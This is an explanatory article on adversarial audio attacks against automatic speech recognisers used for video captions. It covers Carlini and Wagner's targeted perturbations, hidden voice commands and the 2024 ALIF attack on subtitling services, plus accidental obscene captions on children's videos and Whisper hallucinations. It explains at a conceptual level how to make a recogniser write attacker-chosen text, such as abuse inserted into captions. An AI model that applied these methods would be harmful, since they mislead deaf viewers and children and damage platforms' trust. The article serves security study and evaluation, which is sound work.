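# Adversarial attacks on automatic captions in user-uploaded video

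## How uploaded speech becomes captions, and how sound can mislead the machine

Automatic captions are on-screen text of the speech in a video, produced by a speech recogniser, a model that turns sound into text. YouTube and other platforms add them to videos that people upload. Some viewers need them because they are deaf or hard of hearing, and others read them because they are learning the language or the room is noisy. For about a decade, security researchers have known how to make sound that causes a speech recogniser to write something a human listener does not hear. Such sound is usually called adversarial audio. In a video's soundtrack, it could put an attacker's words on the screen while the audience heard ordinary talk, music or apparent noise.

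Nobody appears to have documented a malicious attack on a public video platform's automatic captions. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from accidents in which captioning software turned harmless speech into offensive text. How far the experiments apply to real captions depends a good deal on how the platform processes a soundtrack after upload.

### Who writes the text

On YouTube the default is the platform's own recogniser. It processes the video after upload, and YouTube publishes the captions as soon as they are ready, without waiting for anyone to approve them. In YouTube's *Use automatic captioning*, a help page for uploaders, the company warns that accents, dialects, mispronunciations and background noise can all produce wrong text, and it asks uploaders to check the result. (It also hides potentially inappropriate words by default.)

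Uploaders can supply the text themselves instead. According to YouTube's *Add subtitles and captions*, they can upload a file of timestamped lines, paste in a transcript that YouTube matches to the speech, or type captions while watching. A person chooses the words in each case, so adversarial audio can't change them, though that person can still enter false text.

Creators can also pay an outside service, such as Amazon Transcribe, to produce the text automatically. In *ALIF*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) attack online subtitling and treat both the platform's recogniser and the outside service as possible targets.

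### From soundtrack to screen

Captioning a ten-minute cooking video, with music at the start and talk over a sizzling pan, takes several steps. *Universal Speech Model (USM)* (Zhang and Qin, 2023) presents a Google recogniser meant for YouTube captions and trained on 12 million hours of speech. Two other papers describe more of the steps. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser. *CAST* (Mishra, Bolla and colleagues, 2026) describes a captioning system built around Whisper for the television company Warner Bros. Discovery. YouTube's own process may well differ in detail.

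The software first extracts the soundtrack from the video file and converts it to the format the recogniser takes. Whisper takes 16,000 samples a second, so half a minute of the cooking video becomes 480,000 numbers. The television system then runs a separation model that keeps the voices and removes music and effects.

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, so a captioning system has to split the soundtrack and decide which parts contain speech. A speech detector that is too strict misses quiet words, while one that is too lax sends near-silence to the recogniser, which may then write fluent sentences that nobody spoke or keep repeating one phrase. Recognisers produce false text over silence and music even when no attacker is involved.

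The software next converts the sound into features. Whisper uses a log-Mel spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands for a 25-millisecond slice taken every 10 milliseconds. The 30-second window becomes a grid of 80 by 3,000 values. The grid keeps what its designers think a recogniser needs and drops other detail that a human ear may use, and some attacks exploit that difference.

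In the traditional design an acoustic model then maps the features to units of speech, and a separate language model picks the most probable sequence of words. Newer recognisers often merge the two. Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, sort the current ones into three families:

- Models trained with a method called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), which give a probability for each letter or blank in every short frame of sound.
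- Encoder-decoder models such as Whisper, in which one half of the network digests the sound and the other half writes the text word piece by word piece.
- Models that feed the digested sound into a general-purpose large language model.

Whisper's decoder is a language model that uses the sound as context and can also use the preceding transcript. This helps when the sound is unclear. After "chop the", a mumbled vegetable is more likely to be transcribed as "onion" than as a rarer word. It also means that part of the text comes from what people usually write, regardless of the sound. Early Whisper models tended to add plausible but almost always wrong speaker names because many of the training transcripts included names. Radford and colleagues trained the models to stop doing this.

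Whisper can timestamp its text to the nearest 20 milliseconds, and software uses the timing to lay the words out as captions. At Warner Bros. Discovery, a human reviewer edits the transcript first. Mishra and colleagues found that professional captioners spent about 222 minutes on each hour of programme, even with the improved system. No platform that takes public uploads could plausibly pay for that, which is presumably why YouTube leaves the checking to the uploader. An uploader who is also the attacker will leave the false line in place.

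The transcript has uses beyond captions. YouTube offers auto-translated subtitles, Whisper can translate speech into English in the same step as recognising it, and a platform can index the text for search. Ye, Yu and colleagues, who work on TikTok's moderation models, report in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) that moderation systems often take in a video's sound only as a transcript. A false sentence in the transcript can therefore have effects even if no viewer turns the captions on.

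### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is word error rate. It compares the machine's text with a correct transcript and counts the words the machine substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I), then divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (2026), in *Lost in Transcription*, ran clips of talks through several commercial services and collected the mistakes. One speaker's "So I left my corporate job" became "So I met my pocket job", which has two substitutions in six words, a word error rate of 33%. "Cool year for us" became "Coolio for us", with one substitution and one deletion in four words, or 50%. Inserted words also count as errors, so the rate can pass 100%. If someone says "hello" and the recogniser writes it three times, the rate is 200%.

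YouTube's average error rate on the four talk clips was between 18% and 19%. The television system's was 5.36% on a hundred English programmes, compared with 6.99% for the pipeline it replaced, and Google's 2023 model averaged under 30% across 73 languages of YouTube captions. These figures come from very different material, so they can't be used to rank the systems.

Word error rate is a rough guide to harm. It counts differences that no reader would mind as errors, such as how a dataset splits contractions. Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text before scoring cut the rate by up to half on some datasets. It also gives every mistake the same weight, so an obscenity in place of a harmless word counts as much as "a" in place of "the".

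Viewers do react to errors, though. Kadoma and colleagues showed 207 people short talks with either accurate or faulty subtitles. On a five-point scale, the speakers scored about 3.9 with accurate subtitles and about 3.5 with faulty ones, although the speech was the same. There is no obvious reason why errors caused by an attacker would affect the scores differently.

### Adversarial audio

Write x for the original sound, d for the perturbation (the change the attacker makes to it), f for the recogniser and T for the target phrase, the text the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the quietest d for which

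f(x + d) = T

A computer cannot easily search for that directly, because the recogniser's output jumps from one text to another with nothing in between. So the attacker solves a smoother problem:

minimise loudness(d) + c · loss(x + d, T)

The loss shrinks as the recogniser comes closer to writing T, and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping d quiet. This attack is targeted because it succeeds only if the recogniser writes T, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong text. Researchers usually report a success rate for targeted attacks, the share of attack sounds transcribed as the target phrase, and the increase in word error rate for untargeted ones.

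In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) were the first to show that a slight change to any recording could make a speech recogniser transcribe it as any chosen phrase. Earlier targeted attacks either made new sounds from scratch or could produce only phrases that sounded like the original. Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open CTC recogniser, with white-box access, meaning they could see the whole model and all its parameters.

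DeepSpeech gives a probability for each letter and for a blank 50 times per second of audio. Merging repeated letters and then dropping the blanks produces the text, so many different frame-by-frame sequences spell the same phrase. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the sequences that spell the phrase T.

Because the model was open, the attack could compute whether nudging each sample of the sound up or down would lower the loss. It nudges all the samples, recomputes and repeats, for up to 5,000 rounds. It starts with a high cap on the loudness of d and lowers the cap each time it finds a d that works, until it can find no more.

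The attack was tested on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong phrases picked at random for each. All thousand attempts produced the chosen phrase exactly. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels below the recording, so its peak was about one thirty-fifth as high, and most perturbations were between 15 and 45 decibels below. The paper compares the average gap to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

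Some of the side results bear more directly on captions than the headline one:

- Five-second clips of classical music, with no speech in them, could come out as any chosen sentence, with a perturbation 20 decibels below the music.
- The attack could squeeze in text at 50 characters a second, the most DeepSpeech can output and several times faster than people talk. This took a louder perturbation, 18 decibels below the recording.
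- Making speech vanish from the transcript was easier than changing it. A perturbation more than 45 decibels below the recording was enough.

So in principle a music video could carry captions full of abuse, and a spoken warning could have no captions at all.

Adding a little random noise, too little to disturb the transcription of normal speech, stopped the sounds from working. Versions that survived such noise needed a perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and versions that survived MP3 compression needed one about 15 decibels louder. None of the sounds worked when a loudspeaker played them to a microphone, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that the real-world threat was limited. That conclusion applies better to voice assistants than to uploaded video, which reaches the platform as a file, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between. Compression is the more serious obstacle for video,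 since the sound in the file is usually compressed already and the platform may well compress it again.

### Without access to the model

A commercial recogniser normally returns only text, which makes it a black box to the attacker. The attacker cannot compute how to adjust the audio samples, and an incorrect transcript reveals little about how close the attempt came. According to Cheng and colleagues, attackers therefore tend to start from a recording of the target phrase, which the recogniser already transcribes correctly. They gradually change it towards a harmless sound, submitting each version to check whether the recogniser still outputs that phrase.

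Each submission is a query. By 2024 good methods still needed around 1,500 queries to make one attack sound, and 300,000 queries to Google's speech service cost about $1,200. Large numbers of similar queries can also trigger a provider's intrusion detection, and an update to the recogniser can stop a finished attack sound from working. Attacking a platform's own captions would be slower still, since each query would presumably require uploading a video and waiting for its captions.

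Alternatively, an attacker can build the sound against an open recogniser and hope that it also works on the closed one, which is known as transfer. Carlini and Wagner did not establish whether their attack would transfer. The distinction between open and closed systems is less clear than it was in 2018, however. The television system described above runs an unmodified copy of Whisper large-v3, which anyone can download, so an attacker could have white-box access to its central component without access to the company's servers. The sound would still have to pass through the separation model and the other stages around it.

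### Speech that people cannot follow

*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes an older approach, which aimed to make phones obey commands that their owners could not understand. In the black-box attack, the researchers took clear speech, such as "turn on airplane mode", reduced it to the kind of features a recogniser uses, and rebuilt a sound from those features alone. This removed much of what people rely on to follow speech. If the phone no longer recognised the result, they made it a little clearer, and if people could still understand it, they degraded it further.

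Averaged over three commands, phones recognised 60% of the degraded versions and 85% of the normal ones, while human listeners understood 41% and 81%. Results varied widely by command. The attack worked very well for "OK Google", whose degraded version was recognised by phones 95% of the time and by people 22% of the time. It failed for "Call 911", which listeners transcribed correctly 94% of the time, more often than the clear version.

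The same group also used white-box access to an open recogniser, CMU Sphinx, to synthesise a sound directly from the target phrase instead of starting from a recording. They used about four frames for each speech sound, where a human voice might take a dozen. Sphinx recognised the command in 82 of 100 plays, while only one of 377 listener transcripts matched the phrase. The drawback is that the attack requires this access, and Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) note in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that hidden-command attacks often depend heavily on white-box knowledge of one specific model.

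With an added perturbation, viewers of a video would hear the original talk or music but see unrelated captions. With degraded speech, they would hear garble, and the captions would show the words it was made from. People can sometimes understand degraded speech, however. The researchers judged their degraded version of "Call 911" unintelligible before they tested it, and they were wrong. They attribute this to priming, the tendency to hear a phrase you already have in mind. They knew the command when they judged the sound, and they suggest that "call 911" may be so common a phrase in the United States that their American listeners were also primed to recognise it.

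A viewer with captions on can read the phrase while the sound plays. The listeners in the 2016 study didn't have the phrase in writing, so their scores probably overstate how well degraded speech would stay hidden in a captioned video. The caption may not even be wrong, because if the sound began as somebody saying the target phrase, the recogniser has in a sense transcribed it correctly.

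## Offensive words in the captions of children's videos, with no attacker

Captions can go badly wrong without an attacker. In the largest study of such accidents, *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) searched transcripts of young children's videos for words a parent might object to. The videos were in English and came from popular children's channels on YouTube, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. The researchers searched two transcripts of each video, YouTube's automatic captions and one they made by running Amazon Transcribe on the soundtrack.

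The paper gives the number of videos as 7,103 in one place and 7,013 in another. Its counts for individual channels add up to 7,013, so the larger figure is probably a typo that swapped two digits.

### What counted as an offensive word

The researchers started from two lists: a public collection of more than 1,300 offensive words, and 76 taboo words that children aged one to ten used in a field study in the early 1990s. Both lists include words that are usually harmless, such as "dog", "chicken" and "fairy".

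To identify listed words that are acceptable in children's films, the researchers collected the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated G, which means a film contains nothing to offend parents of young viewers. They removed any word that appeared five or more times in those subtitles, including "stupid", "hell" and "butt". They also removed nationalities and religions by hand, which left 1,301 words.

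Some harmless words survived the filter. "Cocktail" stayed on the list, and so did "ho", which any video about Santa Claus is likely to contain. The researchers therefore picked out 16 words that they considered unsuitable for children in any context. Adding up their figures for each channel gives these totals:

| | YouTube captions | Amazon Transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with at least one of the 1,301 words | 2,768 (39%) | 3,672 (52%) |
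| Count for the 16 worst words | 57 | 813 |

The first row overstates the problem, because some of those words really were in the videos and many are mild. The second row is better evidence of error. Two annotators listened to 100 randomly chosen places where a transcript had one of five of the worst words, and nobody had said the word in any of them. The true share of such places where the word was spoken is therefore probably below about 3%. Most of the sample presumably came from Amazon's transcripts, since most of the words did.

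The meaning of the second row is less clear. The researchers label it a count of words, but they also write that nearly one in ten videos had such a word in at least one of the two transcripts. If each of Amazon's 813 came from a different video, they would cover 11.6% of the videos, so some videos must contain more than one. YouTube's 57 words affected at most 0.8% of the videos.

### Why YouTube's count is so much lower

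Amazon's total is a third higher than YouTube's on the long list and 14 times higher on the list of 16. If Amazon's recogniser were simply less accurate on children's programmes, the two gaps should be roughly similar.

Ramesh and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that YouTube was already filtering the crudest words, as its word mask now does by default, and leaving the milder ones alone. The captions the researchers collected still contained some very crude words, though, so any filter was either incomplete or not switched on everywhere.

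The differences between channels fit the second possibility. Of YouTube's 57 words, 31 came from a single channel, Moonbug Kids, where Amazon's transcripts had 63. On all the other channels together, YouTube had 26 and Amazon had 750. Moonbug Kids may have switched the filter off, but the pattern could also come from a series with a character whose name resembles an offensive word, and the published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

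### One wrong word in nine

In one video, a speaker says "in order to be strong and brave like heracles", and the recogniser wrote "rape" instead of "brave". One wrong word in nine is a word error rate of 11%. Dropping the word "to" instead would have given the same rate, but hardly any viewer would have noticed.

The error's effect on the error rate shrinks further as the passage gets longer. The researchers' excerpt from that video runs to 38 words, and if the rest is correct, its error rate is under 3%. In a ten-minute video with 1,500 spoken words, the same mistake would add less than a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice when comparing recognisers by their average error rates. A company could halve its average error rate without removing any errors of this kind.

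The researchers worried that a child reading along might pick up an offensive word from an otherwise correct caption without knowing that anything is wrong with the word. Captions help children learn to read and follow speech, which is a reason to have them on. But the researchers didn't know how many children watch with captions, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured.

### Where the words come from

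In most of the published examples, the offensive word sounds like the word that was spoken. "Crab" and "crap" differ only in the last consonant, and even people easily confuse them. "Beach towel" became "bitch towel", "buster" became "bastard", and, in an example NewsNation picked out, "that is" became "panties". Ramesh and colleagues listened to the audio and noticed background music, songs and rhymes, baby talk, children's speech and non-native English speakers. They offer these as illustrations and did not measure how much each one contributed to the errors.

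Sound alone doesn't explain why the mistakes tend to be obscene. In an interview with The Indian Express, quoted by Deccan Herald, KhudaBukhsh suggested that the recognisers had learned mostly from adults, who are more likely to say "I love porn" than "I love corn". The researchers found the same preference in a separate language model, Google's BERT. Given "I love" followed by a blank and a choice of those two words, it rated "porn" as more probable. A recogniser that uses similar statistics to resolve an unclear sound would also tend to choose "porn".

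That doesn't fit every case. For the Heracles sentence, a language model given only the text predicted the correct word, "brave", so the recogniser's "rape" presumably came from the audio. The two words share a vowel and the "r" before it, and music could easily blur the rest.

Amazon Transcribe attaches a confidence score to each word, and a large number of the wrongly transcribed offensive words had high scores. Hiding low-confidence words would therefore leave many of them on the screen.

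### Repairing the errors afterwards

Ramesh and colleagues released 652 short clips for testing, 284 with YouTube errors and 368 with Amazon errors. They kept a clip only if the two services largely agreed on the surrounding speech and both annotators agreed on what had really happened in it. Since 284 is far more than 57, most of the YouTube clips must involve words from the long list.

They then tried to correct the errors automatically. Their method blanks out the offensive word, lists words that are similar in either spelling or sound, and uses a language model to choose the one that best fits the sentence. They tested five language models with both kinds of list. The best combination, Megatron with words of similar spelling, ranked the correct word first for 28% of the YouTube errors and 25% of the Amazon ones.

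Those results are poor for a fairly easy version of the task. The researchers tested only cases in which replacing one word would fix the caption and the right word was in the model's vocabulary. Megatron's top prediction was an offensive word in about 17% of the YouTube cases and 15% of the Amazon ones.

Some corrections removed the offensive word but were still wrong. In a video about a dollhouse, one bed is "for Venus", apparently a doll. The recogniser transcribed the name as "penis", and the language model changed it to "pets". A child would no longer see the offensive word, but a deaf viewer would still read something nobody said. Children's videos are full of invented names and half-finished sentences, so the surrounding text often gives little help in finding the right word.

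The right word was among the top five suggestions about 40% of the time, and the researchers propose showing such suggestions to a human editor. They also point out that the picture often shows which word is right. If a crab is on the screen, software that recognises objects could rule out "crap".

### YouTube's response

Wired reported the findings in February 2022, and Slashdot's *YouTube's Captions Insert Explicit Language In Kids' Videos* quotes much of the article. According to Wired, 40% of YouTube videos had a word from the long list, and about 1% had one of the 16 worst words.

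A YouTube spokesperson, Jessica Gibby, told Wired that the company recommends YouTube Kids for children under 13, and that automatic captions can't be seen there. Gibby also said that captions on the standard site improve accessibility and that YouTube was continually working to reduce errors. Ramesh and colleagues had found most English subtitles disabled on YouTube Kids, which supports Gibby's point about the app, but the same videos carried the faulty captions on standard YouTube.

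Many children don't stay on the YouTube Kids app, however. Wired cited a 2020 Pew survey in which 80% of parents with a child aged 11 or younger said the child watched YouTube, and more than half of the children did so daily. Because of how Pew asked the question, the figures may include YouTube Kids as well as the standard site.

The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), where KhudaBukhsh works, later credited this research with prompting YouTube to remove unsafe transcriptions from children's videos. RIT doesn't say how many videos were involved or what YouTube changed.

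### Sentences nobody spoke

Some videos in the 2022 study had no speech. The two services produced transcripts for many of these anyway, and a few of the transcripts contained hate speech. Sound-alikes and unclear pronunciation cannot be the cause, because there were no words to mishear. Researchers call such text a hallucination, and the most detailed evidence on it concerns Whisper.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in April and May 2023. The recordings were interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke or other brain injury. The researchers transcribed each recording twice to find invented text, which tends to differ between runs. They flagged passages that changed between runs and made the transcript longer than the real speech, then checked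 those passages by hand.

They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%, which produced 312 faulty transcriptions over the two runs. They would have missed any invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true share may be higher. The rest of the transcript was often very accurate. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper transcribed the sentence correctly, then added a line about a "blood-soaked stroller".

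The researchers judged 38% of the 312 transcriptions harmful. Some fell into more than one category:

- 19% had violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% had made-up names, relationships or illnesses.
- 8% implied a false authority, for example by thanking viewers or directing readers to a website.

The last group resembles text from online videos. When one speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" In another transcript, it directed readers to the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) gives a likely reason. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody had checked by hand, and stretches of silence, noise or music may have been paired with arbitrary text. A model trained on enough videos that pair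 closing music with a written sign-off could learn to write one whenever the talking stops.

Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text for people whose recordings had a larger share of time without a voice, which is common with aphasia. Videos with long musical passages also have long stretches without a voice, though interviews with stroke patients otherwise poorly represent what people upload. YouTube may avoid some of the worst cases, because it says a video may get no automatic captions if the sound is poor, the speech isn't recognised or the video starts with a long silence.

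### What the average leaves out

A follow-up by Mei, Choi and colleagues, *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (2026), compared six commercial services on 6,185 interview recordings of the same kind, using transcripts from October 2023. At least 0.9% of Whisper's transcripts contained invented text, and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases involved speakers with aphasia. The researchers found none in the transcripts from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft and Rev AI.

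Whisper still had the third-best word error rate of the six, behind Rev AI and Google. Someone choosing by that measure would have ranked the only service that invented sentences above three that invented none. This is stronger evidence than the Heracles example because it shows that the average was misleading across a whole comparison.

Word error rate can't measure captions generated during music or silence, because it divides by the number of spoken words, which is zero. A test for such captions has to count how often any text appears, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) does. Benchmarks that contain only speech can't detect this failure.

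Mei and colleagues also made small edits to some recordings, such as adding a few seconds of silence at the end. Whisper then invented text for 85 recordings of speakers with aphasia and 65 of speakers without it. An uploader could corrupt captions this way on purpose, with no knowledge of the model and no calculation, but could not make Whisper produce a target phrase.

### Current recognisers

Nobody appears to have repeated the study of children's captions with the recognisers of 2025 or 2026. Google has since developed a new model meant for YouTube captions, so the 2022 counts may no longer hold for the site. Researchers could still test newer recognisers on the study's 652 clips. A newer data set, *BLEEP*, has 8,312 recordings of 86 speakers saying 20 swear words and 29 words that sound like them, in both neutral and expressive voices. Researchers could use it to measure how often a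 recogniser confuses the two groups from sound alone, but not how the surrounding sentence affects the result, because every recording is a single word.

The evidence on invented text is more recent. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) found that Whisper repeatedly produced certain phrases when given sounds without speech. In the tests, Whisper large-v3, the version in the television captioning system described earlier, wrote text for 40.3% of such sounds. The text included subtitle-style phrases, applause markers and animal noises.

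Newer recognisers from other companies also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested several on noise files for which the correct output is no text. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, FunASR for 29.3% and a retrained Qwen2-Audio for 35.5%. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, on a test set its developers put together. Mei and colleagues found invented text only in Whisper, but they used recordings of people talking, and these files contain no speech to constrain the output.

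Barański and colleagues collected the recurring phrases and deleted them from finished transcripts, which lowered the word error rate. But people on YouTube often do say "thanks for watching", and a filter that uses only the text can't separate real uses from invented ones. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a modified Whisper, produced none of the harmful inventions on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had flagged, although it got stuck repeating itself on 10 of them. Its developers removed the repeats by deleting any word it timed at less than 50 milliseconds.

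Retraining the model on sounds without speech makes it more likely to write nothing, even when there is speech to transcribe. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that the version that was best at writing nothing when there was no speech also recovered the fewest spoken phrases and deleted 58% of repeated speech. Zolkepli instead collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper tends to invent and added synthetic speech recordings of them to the training data, so that the model learned to write each phrase when it was audible and omit it when it was not.

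The best resulting model wrote text over silence 2.4% of the time, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. On real recordings without a voice, it still wrote text 47.8% of the time, down from 99.9%. For children's channels, missing repeated speech could matter as much as inventing text, since nursery rhymes are mostly repetition.

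## The 2024 attack on subtitling services

The offensive words in children's captions were accidental, but in 2024 Cheng and colleagues, a group led from Zhejiang University, published a method for inserting words into captions deliberately. The method, called ALIF (adversarial linguistic features), appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

ALIF works against voice assistants as well as captions. Its developers called the captioning version a "platform attack". The attacker builds a video's soundtrack so that a subtitling service transcribes it as the attacker's text, but the audience can't understand what it hears. Most of the experiments tested speech services and smart speakers. The subtitling test covered only 33 sounds on three services.

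### The attacker and the motive

Cheng and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a video with adversarial audio as its soundtrack. Viewers who turn the subtitles on then read whatever the attacker chose. The attacker aims either to damage the reputation of the company that provides the video or to traumatize viewers from particular communities.

The recogniser is a black box that returns no confidence scores, and the attacker doesn't know what recordings it was trained on. The attacker has a speech synthesiser and can pay to submit sounds to the target. The finished sound must still work after any update to the recogniser before the video goes up.

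The plan also needs an explanation for what viewers hear. ALIF audio sounds like stuttering speech, and the group expects viewers to blame a poor connection, but didn't test this. Volunteers rated and transcribed the sounds, but nobody asked them what they thought caused the stutter. The stutter would come back at the same second on every replay, unlike a real connection fault, so a single suspicious viewer could probably work out that it was in the soundtrack.

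It is also unclear whose video an attacker would use. An attacker who uploads their own video mainly embarrasses the platform, whose software wrote the words, and anyone who only wants false text on the screen can type it. To embarrass a broadcaster or a popular channel, the attacker would have to get the sound into its soundtrack, perhaps inside an advertisement or a guest's recording. Cheng and colleagues don't describe how that would happen.

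### Distorting the phrase inside a speech synthesiser

A speech synthesiser roughly reverses the steps of a recogniser, which goes from waveform to spectrogram to words. Given the text "unlock the door", the synthesiser first creates an internal representation of its linguistic content, with a list of numbers for each letter. An acoustic model turns those numbers into a spectrogram, and a final stage turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

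Cheng and colleagues argue that the numbers a speech synthesiser uses to represent a phrase should be closely related to those a recogniser uses to choose its words, since both describe the same linguistic content.

Most black-box attacks change the finished waveform, which has 32,000 values for a two-second phrase. ALIF instead changes the synthesiser's internal representation of the phrase, and the synthesiser generates audio from the altered version. The output is still the phrase, but badly garbled.

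Write e for the representation of the target phrase T and S for the steps that turn the representation into sound. As before, d is the perturbation and f the recogniser. The attacker wants to

maximise difference(S(e + d), S(e)) while f(S(e + d)) = T

The attacker looks for a large change to the audio that leaves the recogniser's output the same, whereas Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack looked for the smallest change that would alter the output. A limit on d keeps the phrase from becoming a different one, and another term in the calculation keeps the clip at about its normal length. The method also blurs the spectrogram, which makes the speech even harder to follow.

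ALIF needs so few queries because the synthesiser runs on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker can calculate exactly which change to d will distort the sound most. The attacker queries the recogniser only to check whether it still transcribes the phrase. In older black-box attacks, attackers also had to use the recogniser's answers to guide the search.

The group also works on the representation because the resulting sounds should last longer. Cheng and colleagues borrow a theory from Shamir and colleagues (2021) about the border between the sounds that a recogniser writes as T and those it writes as something else. In this theory, training pulls the border close to the training data and then presses small dents into it. Ordinary adversarial audio ends up just over the border, often inside a dent, so it stops working when a company retrains the recogniser on new recordings and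 the dents move. On this theory, perturbing the representation lets the attacker keep the sound further from the border.

That is plausible, but the group didn't measure how far any of their sounds lay from a border, and couldn't have, because the commercial recognisers were closed. Their procedure also seems to conflict with the argument. It keeps the most distorted version of the phrase that the recogniser still transcribes correctly, which is probably fairly close to the point where the recogniser fails. A test they ran over three months gives better evidence on durability.

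### Twelve phrases on four speech services

The main experiment used ten commands for a phone or smart speaker, such as "unlock the door", "transfer the payment" and "send a message to my mom", and two sentences, "I can't take it anymore" and "darn it". The experiment attacked the speech services of Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech technology company. For each phrase, the group made ten candidate sounds and kept the best one. An attack succeeded if the service output the target phrase.

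The best of the seven versions of the attack succeeded in 46 of 48 attempts, or 95.8%, with about 35 queries for each sound. Cheng and colleagues say in their introduction that the attack achieves at least 95.8% on average, but the rate across all seven versions was about 91%. Microsoft's service was the hardest to fool, with an average of 9.7 phrases out of 12 succeeding, and Amazon's was the easiest, with 11.9.

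The figure of 35 queries is for one candidate, and the group made ten candidates per phrase. Somebody who followed the whole procedure would therefore spend something like 350 queries on each phrase. That is still far below the 1,500 or so of the better earlier attacks and the 30,000 of OCCAM, an earlier attack that also needed nothing but the transcript. (It isn't clear whether the totals for the older attacks leave out repeated tries in the same way.)

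At the price the group quotes for Google's service, 350 queries would cost $1.40 and 1,500 would cost $6, so the saving is small. Making fewer queries probably helps an attacker more by attracting less attention from the provider.

The group also tried a version that does all the distortion on the attacker's computer and submits the result once. About a third of the phrases worked that way, again with ten candidates for each. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) soon went further, with an attack that doesn't query its target at all. It relies on transfer, and its reported success rate against online speech services is 100%.

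For captions, the choice of phrases matters more than the query count. The attacker in the threat model wants to spread disinformation or hurt people, but the test phrases were requests to a smart speaker. The closest to offensive was "Darn it". None was a slur, a threat or a false claim about anyone, and none was longer than six words.

Recognisers may handle abusive phrases differently, though it is hard to say whether better or worse. Since recognisers favour common wording, a familiar command should survive heavy distortion better than an unusual sentence. Tests of older attacks in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provide some evidence for this. Commercial recognisers coped well with a garbled "turn on airplane mode" but failed on garbled wake-up phrases such as "Alexa", and they reduced "tweet goodbye" to "goodbye".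 Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to context, which helps a recogniser infer the rest of a longer command. A slur on its own would lack that help, as would a stranger's name.

Amazon's recogniser wrote crude words hundreds of times when transcribing the children's videos, though nobody had said them, so it clearly isn't strongly biased against writing them. A service may blank out such words afterwards, but that wouldn't stop a false sentence made of polite words.

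Cheng and colleagues later added 20 more commands, among them "tell me a story", "show me the money" and "find a hotel". The attack worked for 79 of the 80 combinations of command and service, and the single-query version worked for 20. The attack wasn't tuned to the first twelve commands, though the new ones are just as short and harmless.

### From speech services to subtitling tools

A developer sends a sound to a speech service through a programming interface and gets text back. A subtitling tool may use a different recogniser or prepare the sound differently first. To test whether the attack transferred, the group took the sounds that had already worked on each company's speech service and submitted them to that company's subtitling product. The products were Microsoft's video editor, Clipchamp, and iFLYTEK's subtitling website. Tencent wasn't part of this test.

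| | Phrases that worked on the speech service | Of those, worked on the subtitling tool | Working sounds that still worked three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 100% |
| Microsoft | 10 of 12 | 5 of 10 | 92% |
| iFLYTEK | 11 of 12 | 5 of 11 | 74% |
| Tencent | 11 of 12 | not tested | 94% |

The last column comes from a separate, larger batch of sounds. In that batch, 15 of 33 sounds (45%) worked on the subtitling tools. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to about 60%.

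Cheng and colleagues interpret the result as confirming the threat to subtitling services. They point out that an attacker who built sounds directly against a subtitling tool would presumably do better than 45%, although they didn't try it. But if the tool had only a website, each query would require uploading a file and waiting for the subtitles.

The test was easy in other respects. Each sound seems to have been a short phrase submitted by itself, whereas in a real video it would sit among other speech, music and noise. The software would have to recognise the garbled stretch as speech, and a recogniser that uses the preceding text might replace an out-of-place phrase with a more likely one. Recompression by the platform could also interfere, since simple filtering or downsampling stopped most of the group's sounds from working.

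The paper also doesn't list which phrases still worked on the subtitling tools, or what the tools wrote for the 18 sounds that failed. What they wrote would be useful to know because a nearly correct transcript of an abusive phrase could do as much harm as a perfect one, while a blank line would give the viewer nothing to wonder about.

The group uses YouTube as its example of a captioning platform when describing the attack, but reports no uploads to YouTube or any other public video site. Although the scenario is called a "platform attack", the group tested products that a creator might use before uploading.

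### After three months

On 1 October 2022 the group collected between 50 and 100 working sounds for each of the four speech services. They submitted the same sounds again on 1 January 2023 and three more times over the next two weeks. Amazon's service still transcribed all of them as the group intended. Tencent's transcribed 94%, Microsoft's about 92% and iFLYTEK's 74%. The later January results matched those of 1 January to two decimal places.

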